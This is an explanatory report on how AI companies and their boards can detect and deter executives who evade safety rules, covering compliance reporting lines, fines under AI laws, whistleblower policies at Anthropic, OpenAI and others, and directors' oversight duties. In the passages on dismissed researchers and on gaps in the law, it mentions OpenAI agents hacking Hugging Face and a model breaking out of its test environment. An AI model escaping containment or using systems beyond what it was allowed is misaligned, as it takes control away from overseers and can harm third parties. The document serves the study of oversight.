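Outsiders may also find it harder to check whether companies use their clawback powers. The SEC has proposed cutting back its executive pay disclosure rules, which now cover clawbacks, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Nears Proposal to Scale Back Executive Compensation Disclosures*. The existing requirements stay in force unless the SEC adopts a final rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposal Would Significantly Reduce Executive Pay Disclosure*.

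### Whom the compliance officer depends on

A chief compliance officer usually reports to the chief executive, the general counsel (the company's top lawyer) or the board. Reporting to the chief executive gives the officer status and early knowledge of decisions, but it also gives the person who most needs watching control over the officer's career. Reporting to the general counsel adds a layer between the officer and the board. The general counsel's main job is to defend the company, which can conflict with the officer's wish to put a problem in writing. For this reason, the US health department's inspector general advises health care companies not to put compliance under the legal department.

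Reporting to the board gives a compliance officer the most independence, but that independence can be slight if the chief executive still sets the officer's pay. The sentencing guidelines' direct-reporting condition covers access to the board but doesn't stop the chief executive from dismissing the officer.

The best evidence that reporting lines matter comes from banks. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, found that during the 2007–2008 crisis, banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and profitability than those whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, found that US banking groups with strong, independent risk management before the crisis took fewer extreme risks. They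 measured strength partly by the chief risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's.

Both results may arise partly because cautious banks choose independent risk officers. They also concern bad bets, which executives often made openly. A reporting line probably helps less when an executive hides the facts from the risk officer too. Such a line would have been useful at BNP Paribas, where managers overruled the compliance staff, but not at Binance, where the compliance chief was part of the scheme.

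Suppose a safety officer holds $4 million in unvested shares and thinks that blocking the chief executive's favourite release carries a 50% chance of dismissal, which would mean losing the shares. Objecting then costs the officer $2 million on average. Suppose also that staying quiet carries a one in three chance of a $1.5 million penalty, the sum in Samuel Lim's proposed settlement over Binance. Silence then costs $500,000 on average, so an officer who thought only about money would stay quiet.

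If the chief executive needed the board's consent to dismiss the officer, and this cut the chance of dismissal to 10%, the expected cost of objecting would be $400,000, less than the cost of not objecting. Letting the shares vest even after a dismissal would remove that cost. The numbers are invented, and many officers would object even if they stood to lose a great deal, but a company shouldn't have to rely on that.

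Paying safety officers partly in shares creates another problem, because delaying a launch can reduce their own pay. Paying them only in cash would avoid this, but a company whose other staff are growing rich on shares may then struggle to fill the post. It could instead give the officer a fixed sum after several years, whatever the share price.

### Fines under the AI laws

An AI company that skips a release review usually gains the value of launching earlier, not everything the model will ever earn. If a company's review would take four weeks and each week of sales brings $25 million in profit, skipping the review gains $100 million. The table assumes that this company has an annual turnover of $20 billion and that authorities discover one violation in three.

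| Law | Maximum fine | Maximum for this company | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | $0.33 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million | $0.33 million |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million | $200 million |

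The state fines would not deter this company even if discovery were certain, since the gain is a hundred times the fine. A court might find several violations in one release, but at these odds of discovery it would have to find more than 300 to deter the company. The state laws may still work in other ways, such as by forcing companies to disclose incidents, but their fines alone give a large developer little reason to obey.

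The EU's maximum fine of $600 million would deter the company as long as the chance of discovery was above one in six. But the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers only in August 2026, so companies can't yet tell how much of the maximum they would pay. If the Commission typically imposed a tenth of it, the fine would be $60 million, and the company would profit even if it were always caught.

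### Shares, rivals and the mission

Executives who own shares can gain far more from a launch than they would lose from a fine. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Someone who owns 1% of a company worth that much gains $50 million if a launch raises its value by 1%, while their share of a $1 million state fine is $10,000. Employees with smaller holdings, including those whose help or silence an evader needs, have the same incentive on a smaller scale.

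Competition increases the gain from breaking a rule, because a company that launches second may lose customers and investors to the first. But the harm from waiting is easy to exaggerate. OpenAI, for example, quickly replaced GPT-6.1 Astra after shelving it. Competition also gives leaders an excuse, because if they expect a rival to release an equally dangerous model anyway, they can tell themselves that following the rule would protect nobody.

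Money doesn't explain every leader's choices. Sam Altman received no shares when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and both OpenAI and Anthropic describe their purpose as making advanced AI benefit humanity. Jacob Coxon said Anthropic's staff believed they had to win the race, and someone could also use that belief to justify breaking a rule.

Fines are least likely to deter a leader who believes that a rival's victory would endanger humanity. In the deterrence condition, *G* includes whatever the leader cares about, and this leader may value winning more than any sum a court could impose, and might see even prison as a reasonable sacrifice. In any case, the company would pay the fine.

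A leader who cares more about a mission than money may fear penalties that threaten the mission more than fines. Such penalties include removal from the company or a ban on using the model. A founder who would not be deterred by a $600 million fine might hesitate if the directors could take away her control of the company the same day. But the threat works only if the directors find out what she is doing before she has achieved her aim.

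## Reporting channels and whistleblowers

Even directors who can dismiss a chief executive immediately usually depend on one of her subordinates to tell them about misconduct. A senior insider may be able to approve her own exemption, limit the logs or reassign an auditor, but colleagues who saw what she did still know about it. Tips, which exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's study, therefore probably matter most when the wrongdoer outranks the people who run the other controls.

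To work against a senior person, a reporting channel needs:

- anonymity, because the accused can damage the career of anyone she identifies;
- a recipient the accused does not control;
- a duty to investigate, because a recipient who is free to do nothing may prefer that to confronting a powerful colleague.

Siemens lacked the last of these in 2003, when a lawyer's warning reached the chief financial officer and went no further.

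Anonymity is hardest to protect when few people know the secret. If only an executive and three engineers know about a copy of the model weights, an anonymous report leaves the executive with three suspects. Whoever receives the report can make its source harder to guess by checking several executives' access records at once, as if it were a routine audit.

### Who exposes fraud at large companies

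*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced who first brought to light each of 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with assets above $750 million.

"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" examined how frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than any other group. The media and regulators from outside the financial markets, such as health care or energy regulators, each accounted for 13%. Auditors accounted for 10% and the SEC for 7%, although looking for misstatements is part of their job. The paper attributes the employees' larger share partly to what they learn about a fraud in the course of their work.

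These were large frauds that led to shareholder lawsuits, so they are closer to what senior insiders might do than the cases in ACFE's sample, which includes many thefts by junior staff. But the study counts only people whose information became public. It would miss an employee who persuaded the directors to stop a fraud quietly, so the 17% is weak evidence of how well internal channels work.

### Whether company hotlines work

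Soltes (2020), in *Paper versus Practice*, contacted the hotlines of nearly 250 companies as an employee with a concern might. About one in five had a fault that hindered reporting, such as a phone number that no longer worked or an email address that rejected messages.

A fault of this kind is easy to fix, and a company that had called its own hotline would have found it. Soltes's result is a lower bound on how often hotlines fail as a check on executives, because a hotline can answer promptly and still pass the report to the person it accuses, which his test did not cover.

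*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) compared the number of internal reports at each company with its later legal trouble, using records of more than a million reports from NAVEX, a company that runs hotlines for other companies. In a 2018 summary of the research, Stubben and Welch reported that a one standard deviation increase in the use of internal reporting systems was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over the next three years.

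Directors should therefore worry more about a hotline that receives no reports than one that receives many. The study can't establish that the reports prevented lawsuits, because a company whose managers listen to complaints may both attract more reports and behave better. Much of what employees report also concerns how colleagues and managers treat them, so a company could handle thousands of those complaints well and still suppress one about its chief executive.

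### Retaliation and rewards

Employees who report misconduct put their jobs at risk. Of the employees whom Dyck and colleagues could identify in the 2010 study, 82% were fired, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. These employees publicly exposed major frauds, so the figure is probably lower for ordinary internal complaints.

Yet internal reports carry their own risk. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites two figures on people who took cases to the SEC. Of the successful whistleblowers in 2021, 75% had first reported inside their company. Of the retaliation cases the SEC documented, 95% involved people who had done so. (AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a non-profit that supports employees of AI companies.) If both figures described the same group of people, those who reported internally first would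 have suffered retaliation about six times as often as those who went straight to the SEC:

(95 ÷ 75) ÷ (5 ÷ 25) ≈ 6.3

The figures describe different groups, so their ratio is only a rough guide. A large gap is still plausible, because a company can't easily punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

Money can offset some of the risk of reporting. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. This matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries. A gap that large suggests that rewards help, although health care also differs from other industries in ways unrelated to rewards.

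The SEC can also pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. This incentive may now be weaker, since Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) describes lower awards and reduced enforcement by the SEC and the Justice Department.

Rewards based on fines would do little for AI safety. Even a 30% share of California's maximum fine would be only $300,000, and the state's law offers no such share. An employee with $4 million in unvested stock would need a stronger reason to report. A company could instead offer a large fixed reward, which its independent directors would pay after confirming the report.

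Rewards and protection matter most when an act has few witnesses. If *w* people know about an evasion and each independently reports it with probability *q*, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*w*

If each witness independently has a 10% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one reports is 88% with 20 witnesses but only 27% with three. If rewards and protection raised each witness's chance to 30%, the chance of a report with three witnesses would be 66%.

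### Anthropic's reporting policy

Anthropic has a separate policy for reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It first published the policy in December 2025, revised it internally in February 2026, and posted the revision on March 24. The revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations. The policy does not cover every kind of misconduct. AIWI reports that other policies, which were not public in December 2025, cover the rest.

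By default, an employee's report goes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who in December 2025 was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. The officer also approves Anthropic's Risk Reports jointly with the chief executive, so an employee who thinks a Risk Report is false would be complaining to one of the two people who approved it.

Under the version that AIWI examined, a report about the officer would go to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. She is also a founder and a director, and the sister of Dario Amodei, the chief executive.

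**Anonymity.** Employees can report through a platform run by NAVEX, which also supplied Stubben and Welch's data. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine AI companies by a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, gives Anthropic full marks for letting investigators and anonymous reporters exchange messages. Investigators often need to ask follow-up questions, and an anonymous report can easily go nowhere if they can't.

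Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied until February 2026, required the Responsible Scaling Officer to update the board regularly on substantial cases and overall trends, so the officer could decide which cases were substantial. California law now requires more of large developers, which must share safety disclosures and the company's responses with their directors at least once a quarter.

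**Informal conversations.** An employee who is unsure whether something breaks the rules can discuss it without making a formal report, but the conversation does not trigger an investigation. This helps with honest uncertainty. It is risky when someone is deliberately evading the rules, because the employee may believe he has reported a violation when nobody has a duty to investigate it. Whoever he talks to should tell him plainly whether he has made a formal report.

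Anthropic's published policy names no clearly independent recipient for a report about Dario Amodei. The Responsible Scaling Officer works closely with him, and the president is his sister. Either might handle the report fairly, but an employee deciding whether to risk a career can't be expected to assume so. The Future of Life Institute's index gives Anthropic zero out of ten on whether it has a separate channel for reports about senior executives or directors.

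That score may understate the reporting routes Anthropic has, because the index gives zero when no information is found and Anthropic redacted parts of the public version. Outsiders can't tell whether employees have another route, such as a named independent director. Anthropic could settle this by publishing such a route. A director elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust would be a good choice, since the chief executive doesn't decide whether that director keeps the seat.

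### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) sets out a broader system that covers everything from harassment to unsafe models. Staff can report through an anonymous Integrity Line, which the Compliance team manages. The next step depends on whether the report concerns misconduct or what OpenAI calls an AI safety concern.

Under OpenAI's policy, a credible allegation of misconduct leads to an investigation. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. It checks for conflicts of interest before assigning a case. The investigator gathers documents, interviews people and takes the findings to "the appropriate manager", who helps decide the outcome and any discipline. The policy does not specify who that manager is when the accused is the chief executive. OpenAI may notify the board's Audit Committee of serious allegations,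 but the policy does not require it to.

OpenAI says its review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation. Compliance checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may conclude that they are, or pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

This is reasonable for honest disagreements about risk, which an investigator can't settle by interviewing witnesses. It works badly when the person entitled to make the decision is the problem. OpenAI's safety framework allows leadership to accept a remaining risk, so a review could end once it found that the chief executive was entitled to decide, even if he had withheld a test result from the directors.

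OpenAI lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, but it treats intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. An employee who suspects deliberate evasion should say so explicitly, because misconduct reports lead to an investigation.

Outside assessments disagree on whether OpenAI's policy provides a separate channel for reports about senior executives. The Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI ten out of ten for such a channel, in an assessment that also drew on the company's survey answers. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found no commitment in the policy to a separate process when senior leaders are involved, and no right of appeal. The policy's text supports AIWI. At least one of the institute's other scores is doubtful, since it gives OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, which the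 policy expressly offers.

AIWI nonetheless considered the policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company had published. It thought OpenAI had significantly or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations on the previous version.

OpenAI says it may contact someone 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes to ask about retaliation. That would catch a manager who retaliates quickly in anger, but an executive can delay retaliation until the next round of promotions or redundancies. The Future of Life Institute looks for at least 12 months of monitoring, and none of the nine companies it assessed scored a point for this.

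### The researchers dismissed in 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which raises the question of whom employees may talk to outside the company. The researchers dispute the allegation and say they dealt with outsiders no more than their jobs required.

The opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026) includes the accounts of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been a point of contact for an independent evaluator investigating how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email because of a fault in OpenAI's systems and reported it within minutes.

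Koch leads AIWI and campaigns for stronger protection, so the article is not neutral. OpenAI has published no evidence that would let outsiders judge. Sharing confidential material can be a breach even when the recipient works on safety. But if Balesni's account is right, employees have learned that they can lose their jobs for talking to evaluators.

The written policy would not by itself have protected such conversations. It lets staff report concerns to an "outside authority" without telling OpenAI first, and lists regulators, law enforcement and legislatures. Independent evaluators are not on the list, and unauthorised disclosure to third parties is misconduct under the policy. A company that invites evaluators in should tell its staff in writing what they may discuss with them, so that an executive can't decide afterwards that an awkward conversation broke the rules.

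### What is known of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

None of the other three leading American developers has published a full whistleblowing policy. Most public information comes from their codes of conduct and their answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey, which outsiders cannot easily check. The table is current as of mid-2026, except for Anthropic's route for reports about the officer, which comes from the December 2025 version of its policy.

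| Company | Policy public? | Who receives a safety report | A report about top leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for its safety framework | Responsible Scaling Officer | Goes to the president if it concerns the officer; no other route is public |
| OpenAI | Yes | Compliance, among others | Compliance may tell a board committee |
| Google DeepMind | No | Several recipients, by its own account | Staff can go to a director or board committee, by its own account |
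| Meta | No | Under planned rules, an internal governance body, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk | No separate route is public |
| xAI | No | Not public | Not public |

Google DeepMind's answers describe the strongest arrangement for reporting top leaders, because staff could bypass management altogether. But employees need to know about the route and trust it, and the institute gave the company two out of ten for making its policy accessible.

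Meta's plans are flawed because all reports about AI risk would go to the chief AI officer, among others, and Meta has published no exception for reports about that officer. Meta has also enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who published a critical memoir. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Her book is not about AI safety, but Meta's AI researchers will have noticed how the company treats former colleagues who criticise it.

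xAI has said that its employees are protected if they tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. It scored 1.0 out of 10 for the quality of its policy, compared with 5.7 for Anthropic, 5.6 for Google DeepMind, 5.4 for OpenAI and 4.7 for Meta. The low score partly reflects secrecy, since the company did not answer the 2026 survey. Employees deciding whether to report an executive may have access to more information than the institute did.

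### OpenAI's exit agreements

Companies can also silence people through contracts. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign although nearly $2 million was at stake (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

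OpenAI backed down after journalists reported the terms, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about dangers from AI. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported OpenAI's reply that it already had an anonymous hotline. OpenAI had introduced this hotline, the Integrity Line, only that April.

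In a further complaint in July, whistleblowers told the SEC that OpenAI's agreements could have penalised employees who took concerns to federal regulators, and had made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*). The alleged terms were potentially more serious than the ban on public criticism, because US law does not allow companies to obstruct reports to the SEC.

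In October 2024, OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its reporting policy. It has since told the Future of Life Institute that it uses non-disparagement clauses only in particular cases where both sides agree not to criticise each other. Its confidentiality agreements still bar current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, but OpenAI (2026) says the agreements do not override their right to make legally protected disclosures.

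The episode gives some reason for optimism, since public pressure changed the terms within weeks. But the old terms had worked until someone was willing to risk a fortune to expose them. Employees who had signed the agreements could not safely explain what was in them, which helped keep the terms hidden.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53 has protected some whistleblowers at AI companies since January 2026. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who reports a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate.

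Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the reporter monthly updates. They must share the disclosures with directors and officers every quarter, except anyone a report accuses. This exclusion is the clearest legal answer to the problem of reports that accuse powerful people. But quarterly reports to directors are too slow to stop someone who can copy model weights in an hour.

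Late amendments to California's AI law limited its whistleblower protections to employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, as reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer who maintains the servers and sees an executive copy the weights might not be covered. An older California law would still protect that engineer for reporting a suspected crime, but not for reporting a danger that broke no law. Illinois has passed similar provisions, which take effect in January 2027.

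A 2019 European Union directive requires employers with at least 50 workers to run a confidential reporting channel with an impartial recipient. The employer must acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. Workers can also report directly to the authorities and, in limited circumstances such as an imminent danger to the public, to the press.

The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous online channel for reports of AI Act violations in November 2025, and the EU Whistleblower Directive's protection against retaliation has covered these reports since August 2, 2026. Someone in San Francisco could also use the channel, but would probably struggle to enforce European employment rights against an American employer.

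The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had passed neither when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. The Act would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one had broken a law. The amendment would also cover contractors.

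Existing federal whistleblower protection can discourage people from reporting to their own company first. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, protect only those who have reported to the SEC. Someone who tells only the board about false financial accounts has to rely on other laws.

### Dangers that break no law

Several of the acts that matter most at an AI company fall into the gaps between these laws.

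The most common case is likely to be a breach of a voluntary promise. Anthropic keeps its legal commitments in a Frontier Compliance Framework and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. An employee who reported an executive for ignoring a safeguard that appears only in the voluntary policy might not be reporting a violation of any law. Anthropic promises in its own policy to protect the employee, but that promise is weaker than a statute if the company's leaders want to retaliate.

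A danger can also be too small or too uncertain to count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, which requires that the risk could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An executive who released a model likely to help criminals kill 20 people would not meet that threshold. An executive who suppressed an early warning sign might not meet it either, because nobody could yet say how much harm would follow.

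Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who realised before July 2026 that a model might break out of its test environment, as one did when it reached Hugging Face's systems, and who told the government. They think it is unclear whether the employee would have been protected. The federal bill would help, because it would require only that the employee reasonably believed the danger was substantial and specific.

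Secret loyalties are harder to classify because SB 53 does not mention them. An employee who found one would have to argue that it created a catastrophic risk or made the company's public safety statements false. Either argument might succeed, but the employee would have to make it before knowing what the model was meant to do.

Companies could close much of this gap without waiting for Congress. AIWI warns that internal policies generally create no enforceable rights unless written to do so, and that standard American employment terms allow dismissal at will. An AI company could use its employment contracts to protect employees who report safety concerns in good faith, even about lawful conduct, and promise that those it dismisses keep their shares until an independent arbitrator has ruled. An executive who wanted to punish such an employee by taking their shares would then first have to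 convince someone outside the company.

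## Board oversight

Inside a company, a report about the chief executive is useful only if it reaches the board of directors, which can dismiss the chief executive, reverse a decision or hire investigators who answer only to the board. Delaware law, which governs OpenAI, Anthropic and most large American companies, puts a company's business under the board's direction. But shareholders elect the directors, so a founder who holds most of the votes can replace a board that opposes him.

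The board's main weakness is that it gets most of its information from management. Executives usually prepare the board's papers, propose its agenda and decide which employees speak to it. Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on what officers tell them. Part-time directors could hardly do the job otherwise, but the rule also makes it easier for a chief executive who lies convincingly to mislead them.

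### What the law requires of directors

Delaware judges have gradually built up a duty of oversight, whose history J. Travis Laster, one of those judges, traces in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023). In 1963 the state's Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion did not have to run a "corporate system of espionage" against their own staff. In 1996 another Delaware judge, William Allen, narrowed that excuse in a case about Caremark, a health care company. Allen wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that information about legal compliance reaches them. Directors can now breach the duty in two ways:

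- they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting problems to the board;
- they have a system but consciously fail to monitor it, or ignore its warnings.

For years, directors' duty of oversight seemed to have little force. That changed with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), a case about the American ice cream maker Blue Bell. Three people died in 2015 after listeria contaminated its products. The shareholder who sued alleged that ten tests in 2014 had found listeria and that managers knew. The board's 2014 minutes mention sanitation once, when an executive reported that an outside audit had gone well.

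Food safety was "mission critical" for Blue Bell, which sold little except ice cream, but its board had no committee for food safety, set aside no regular time for it, and did not require managers to pass on important safety reports. The directors argued that the company had safety manuals and that regulators inspected its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected this defense because the inspectors reported to management and the board had made no effort of its own to stay informed.

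Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, applied the same reasoning to Boeing, whose 737 MAX planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019. Boeing had more of the usual compliance structures than Blue Bell, including an audit committee, an internal audit group, and a chief compliance officer who reported to both that committee and the chief executive. But nobody had assigned any of them to monitor aircraft safety, and the board created a committee for it only after the second crash.

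Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive, first wrote to the directors about a week after the first crash. He told them the fleet was safe, and later blamed the pilots and poor maintenance. Zurn found that the board "passively accepted" what management told it. In February 2019 the directors chose to delay their own investigation, and the second crash came weeks later. The executives in charge of engineering and safety at the airliner division did not present to the board until April.

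In both cases the judges decided only whether a lawsuit could continue, so they took the shareholders' well-supported allegations as true. Neither ruling found that a director had broken the law. The rulings also don't show that better reporting would have prevented the deaths, although it would have given the directors a chance to intervene.

### How hard it is to hold directors liable

Allen called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win. Shareholders must show that directors acted in bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were neglecting their duty and were not merely careless.

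Sidley's *Board's Good-Faith Oversight of "Mission Critical" Risks Insulates Directors from "Caremark" Claim* (2022) counted five cases in the three years from 2019 in which Delaware courts refused to dismiss a Caremark claim. These rulings led some lawyers to wonder whether the standard had become easier to meet. JD Supra, a legal news site, reported that Boeing's case ended in a $237.5 million settlement. Insurers paid it, so the directors lost little money.

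Having a reporting system usually protects directors from liability even when the system fails. Strine cites an earlier lawsuit over backdated share options, in which managers had deliberately kept information from the audit committee and a judge dismissed the claim against the directors. That is fair to directors who were deceived, but it means the law gives boards much more reason to set up a reporting system than to make sure a dishonest chief executive can't control it.

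Corporate officers have a duty of oversight too. In the McDonald's case, shareholders accused David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, of ignoring sexual harassment and committing it himself. The court held that officers must look for warning signs in their own area and either deal with them or report them upward. An officer with credible information that the company is breaking the law can't ignore it, even if it concerns another department.

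A head of safety who knows that the chief executive has hidden a test result from the board has a legal duty to the company that overrides loyalty to the boss, which helps if the subordinate is frightened. But the duty is hard to enforce. Shareholders who want to sue on a company's behalf must normally ask the board to sue first, unless they can show that the directors couldn't decide impartially. The McDonald's shareholders had not asked, so Laster dismissed the claim against Fairhurst five weeks after his first ruling, in *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1* (2023).

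The judge dismissed the claims against the company's directors the same day. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims Against Directors* explains that the shareholders had criticised the board's response to the warnings, and that a poor response does not amount to bad faith.

Evidence may also be harder to get than it was for the Blue Bell and Boeing shareholders, who built their cases on internal documents. In March 2025 Delaware limited most shareholder requests for company records to formal ones, such as minutes and board papers. If an executive lies to directors by phone, a shareholder will have less evidence to find than if the lie were in board papers.

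### A central safety risk at an AI company

If a company sells little besides AI models, a court would probably treat the safety of those models as mission critical. The risks most likely to count are models that help with biological or cyber attacks, models that escape human control, and theft of the model weights. The argument is weaker for a company with many other businesses, such as Google's parent, Alphabet.

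Directors' duty of oversight is firmest where the law already regulates the danger, as with food and aircraft. Courts have been less willing to blame directors for bad business risks. Strine mentions a failed claim against the directors of Citigroup, which lost billions of dollars on risky mortgages. Directors might therefore argue that an executive who ignores a voluntary safety promise creates only a business risk. California's SB 53 weakens that argument for large AI developers, because they can now break the law by violating their own published frameworks.

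An AI company's board that took the Blue Bell and Boeing rulings seriously would give one committee responsibility for model safety and put the subject on its agenda at fixed intervals. It would also list the reports that must reach it whether or not management thinks them important:

- the results of dangerous-capability tests, including tests that staff repeated or withdrew;
- every exception to the safety framework, with the name of the person who asked for it;
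- any access by executives to model weights;
- powerful models that the company uses only internally.

A list of expected reports and their due dates lets directors notice when one is missing. If the March report on executive access doesn't arrive, for example, a director can ask why. Blue Bell's directors expected no reports, so they had no reason to notice that none came. The list does not help directors detect a false report that arrives on time.

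### Whether better boards have less fraud

Early research linked a higher share of outside directors to less accounting fraud. *An Empirical Analysis of the Relation Between the Board of Director Composition and Financial Statement Fraud* (Beasley, 1996) compared 75 companies that had committed accounting fraud with 75 similar ones that had not. Outside directors made up about 50% of the boards at the fraudulent companies and about 65% at the others. Having an audit committee made no significant difference to the likelihood of fraud.

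A later study, *Fraudulent Financial Reporting: 1998–2007* (COSO, 2010), was less encouraging. It examined 347 companies that the SEC had accused of accounting fraud. The SEC named the chief executive, the finance chief or both in 89% of the cases. The accused companies' boards did not differ meaningfully in size, composition, experience or meeting frequency from those of similar companies that had not been accused.

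COSO suggested that new governance rules had made boards look more alike. If so, counting independent directors became a less useful way to compare boards once every company had to have them, much as counting training courses does little to identify a good compliance program. A director can also meet the formal definition of independence and still owe the chief executive a great deal, so the result doesn't show that independence is useless.

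*CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud* (Khanna, Kim and Lu, 2015) found that companies were more likely to commit fraud, and less likely to be caught, when the chief executive had appointed more of the other top executives and directors. Chief executives with many appointees were also less likely to lose their jobs once a fraud came to light. Ties through shared employers, universities or clubs had no significant effect.

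These results are estimates from a statistical model, since nobody can observe undetected fraud, and dominant chief executives may differ in other ways. But the explanation is plausible, because people who owe their jobs to the chief executive have a reason to help with fraud, or at least ignore it, that old classmates lack.

In the Blue Bell case, for example, the Supreme Court doubted that one director, W. J. Rankin, could decide impartially whether to sue the chief executive. Rankin had started at the company as assistant to the chief executive's father and risen to finance chief, and the family had led a campaign that put his name on a college building. He had once voted against the chief executive on whether the same person should hold that job and chair the board. The vote did not remove the court's doubt, because suing someone is a far more serious step than voting against them.

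Founder-led AI companies do badly by this measure because the founders have usually chosen most of the senior staff. Their boards should check who first proposed each director. A director recruited by the chief executive may be excellent at strategy but the wrong person to lead an investigation of the chief executive.

### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Five days later, OpenAI said he would return.

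OpenAI's board had six members: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The board governed a non-profit that controlled the business, so investors had no vote on who ran the company, and on paper the board was unusually free to dismiss its chief executive.

Toner and McCauley both testified about what led to the decision at the 2026 trial over Elon Musk's lawsuit. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner said it began when Sutskever came to her with concerns. She said there was no single cause, and described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman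 of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

Altman rejected the testimony that depicted him as dishonest and told the court he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Musk's lawyers also questioned him about OpenAI's dealings with companies in which he has a financial stake, including the fusion company Helion and the chip company Cerebras. Such stakes are a standard reason for directors to want information that doesn't come from the chief executive, though they are not evidence of wrongdoing.

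Sutskever testified in an October 2025 deposition that he sent the memo only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He said he had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman.

At many companies, no one as senior as Sutskever would have gone to the outside directors, and the board would have been in a worse position. Still, OpenAI's directors learned much of what they knew from two executives, one of whom had waited a long time to speak. Sutskever also acknowledged that he had not checked some of the claims with the people involved.

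### Which link failed

Noticing and reporting both worked at OpenAI, though slowly. The directors then acted, but their decision did not hold against staff and investors.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many had money at stake, because the company had been arranging a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, signed the letter. So did Sutskever, who testified that he had changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

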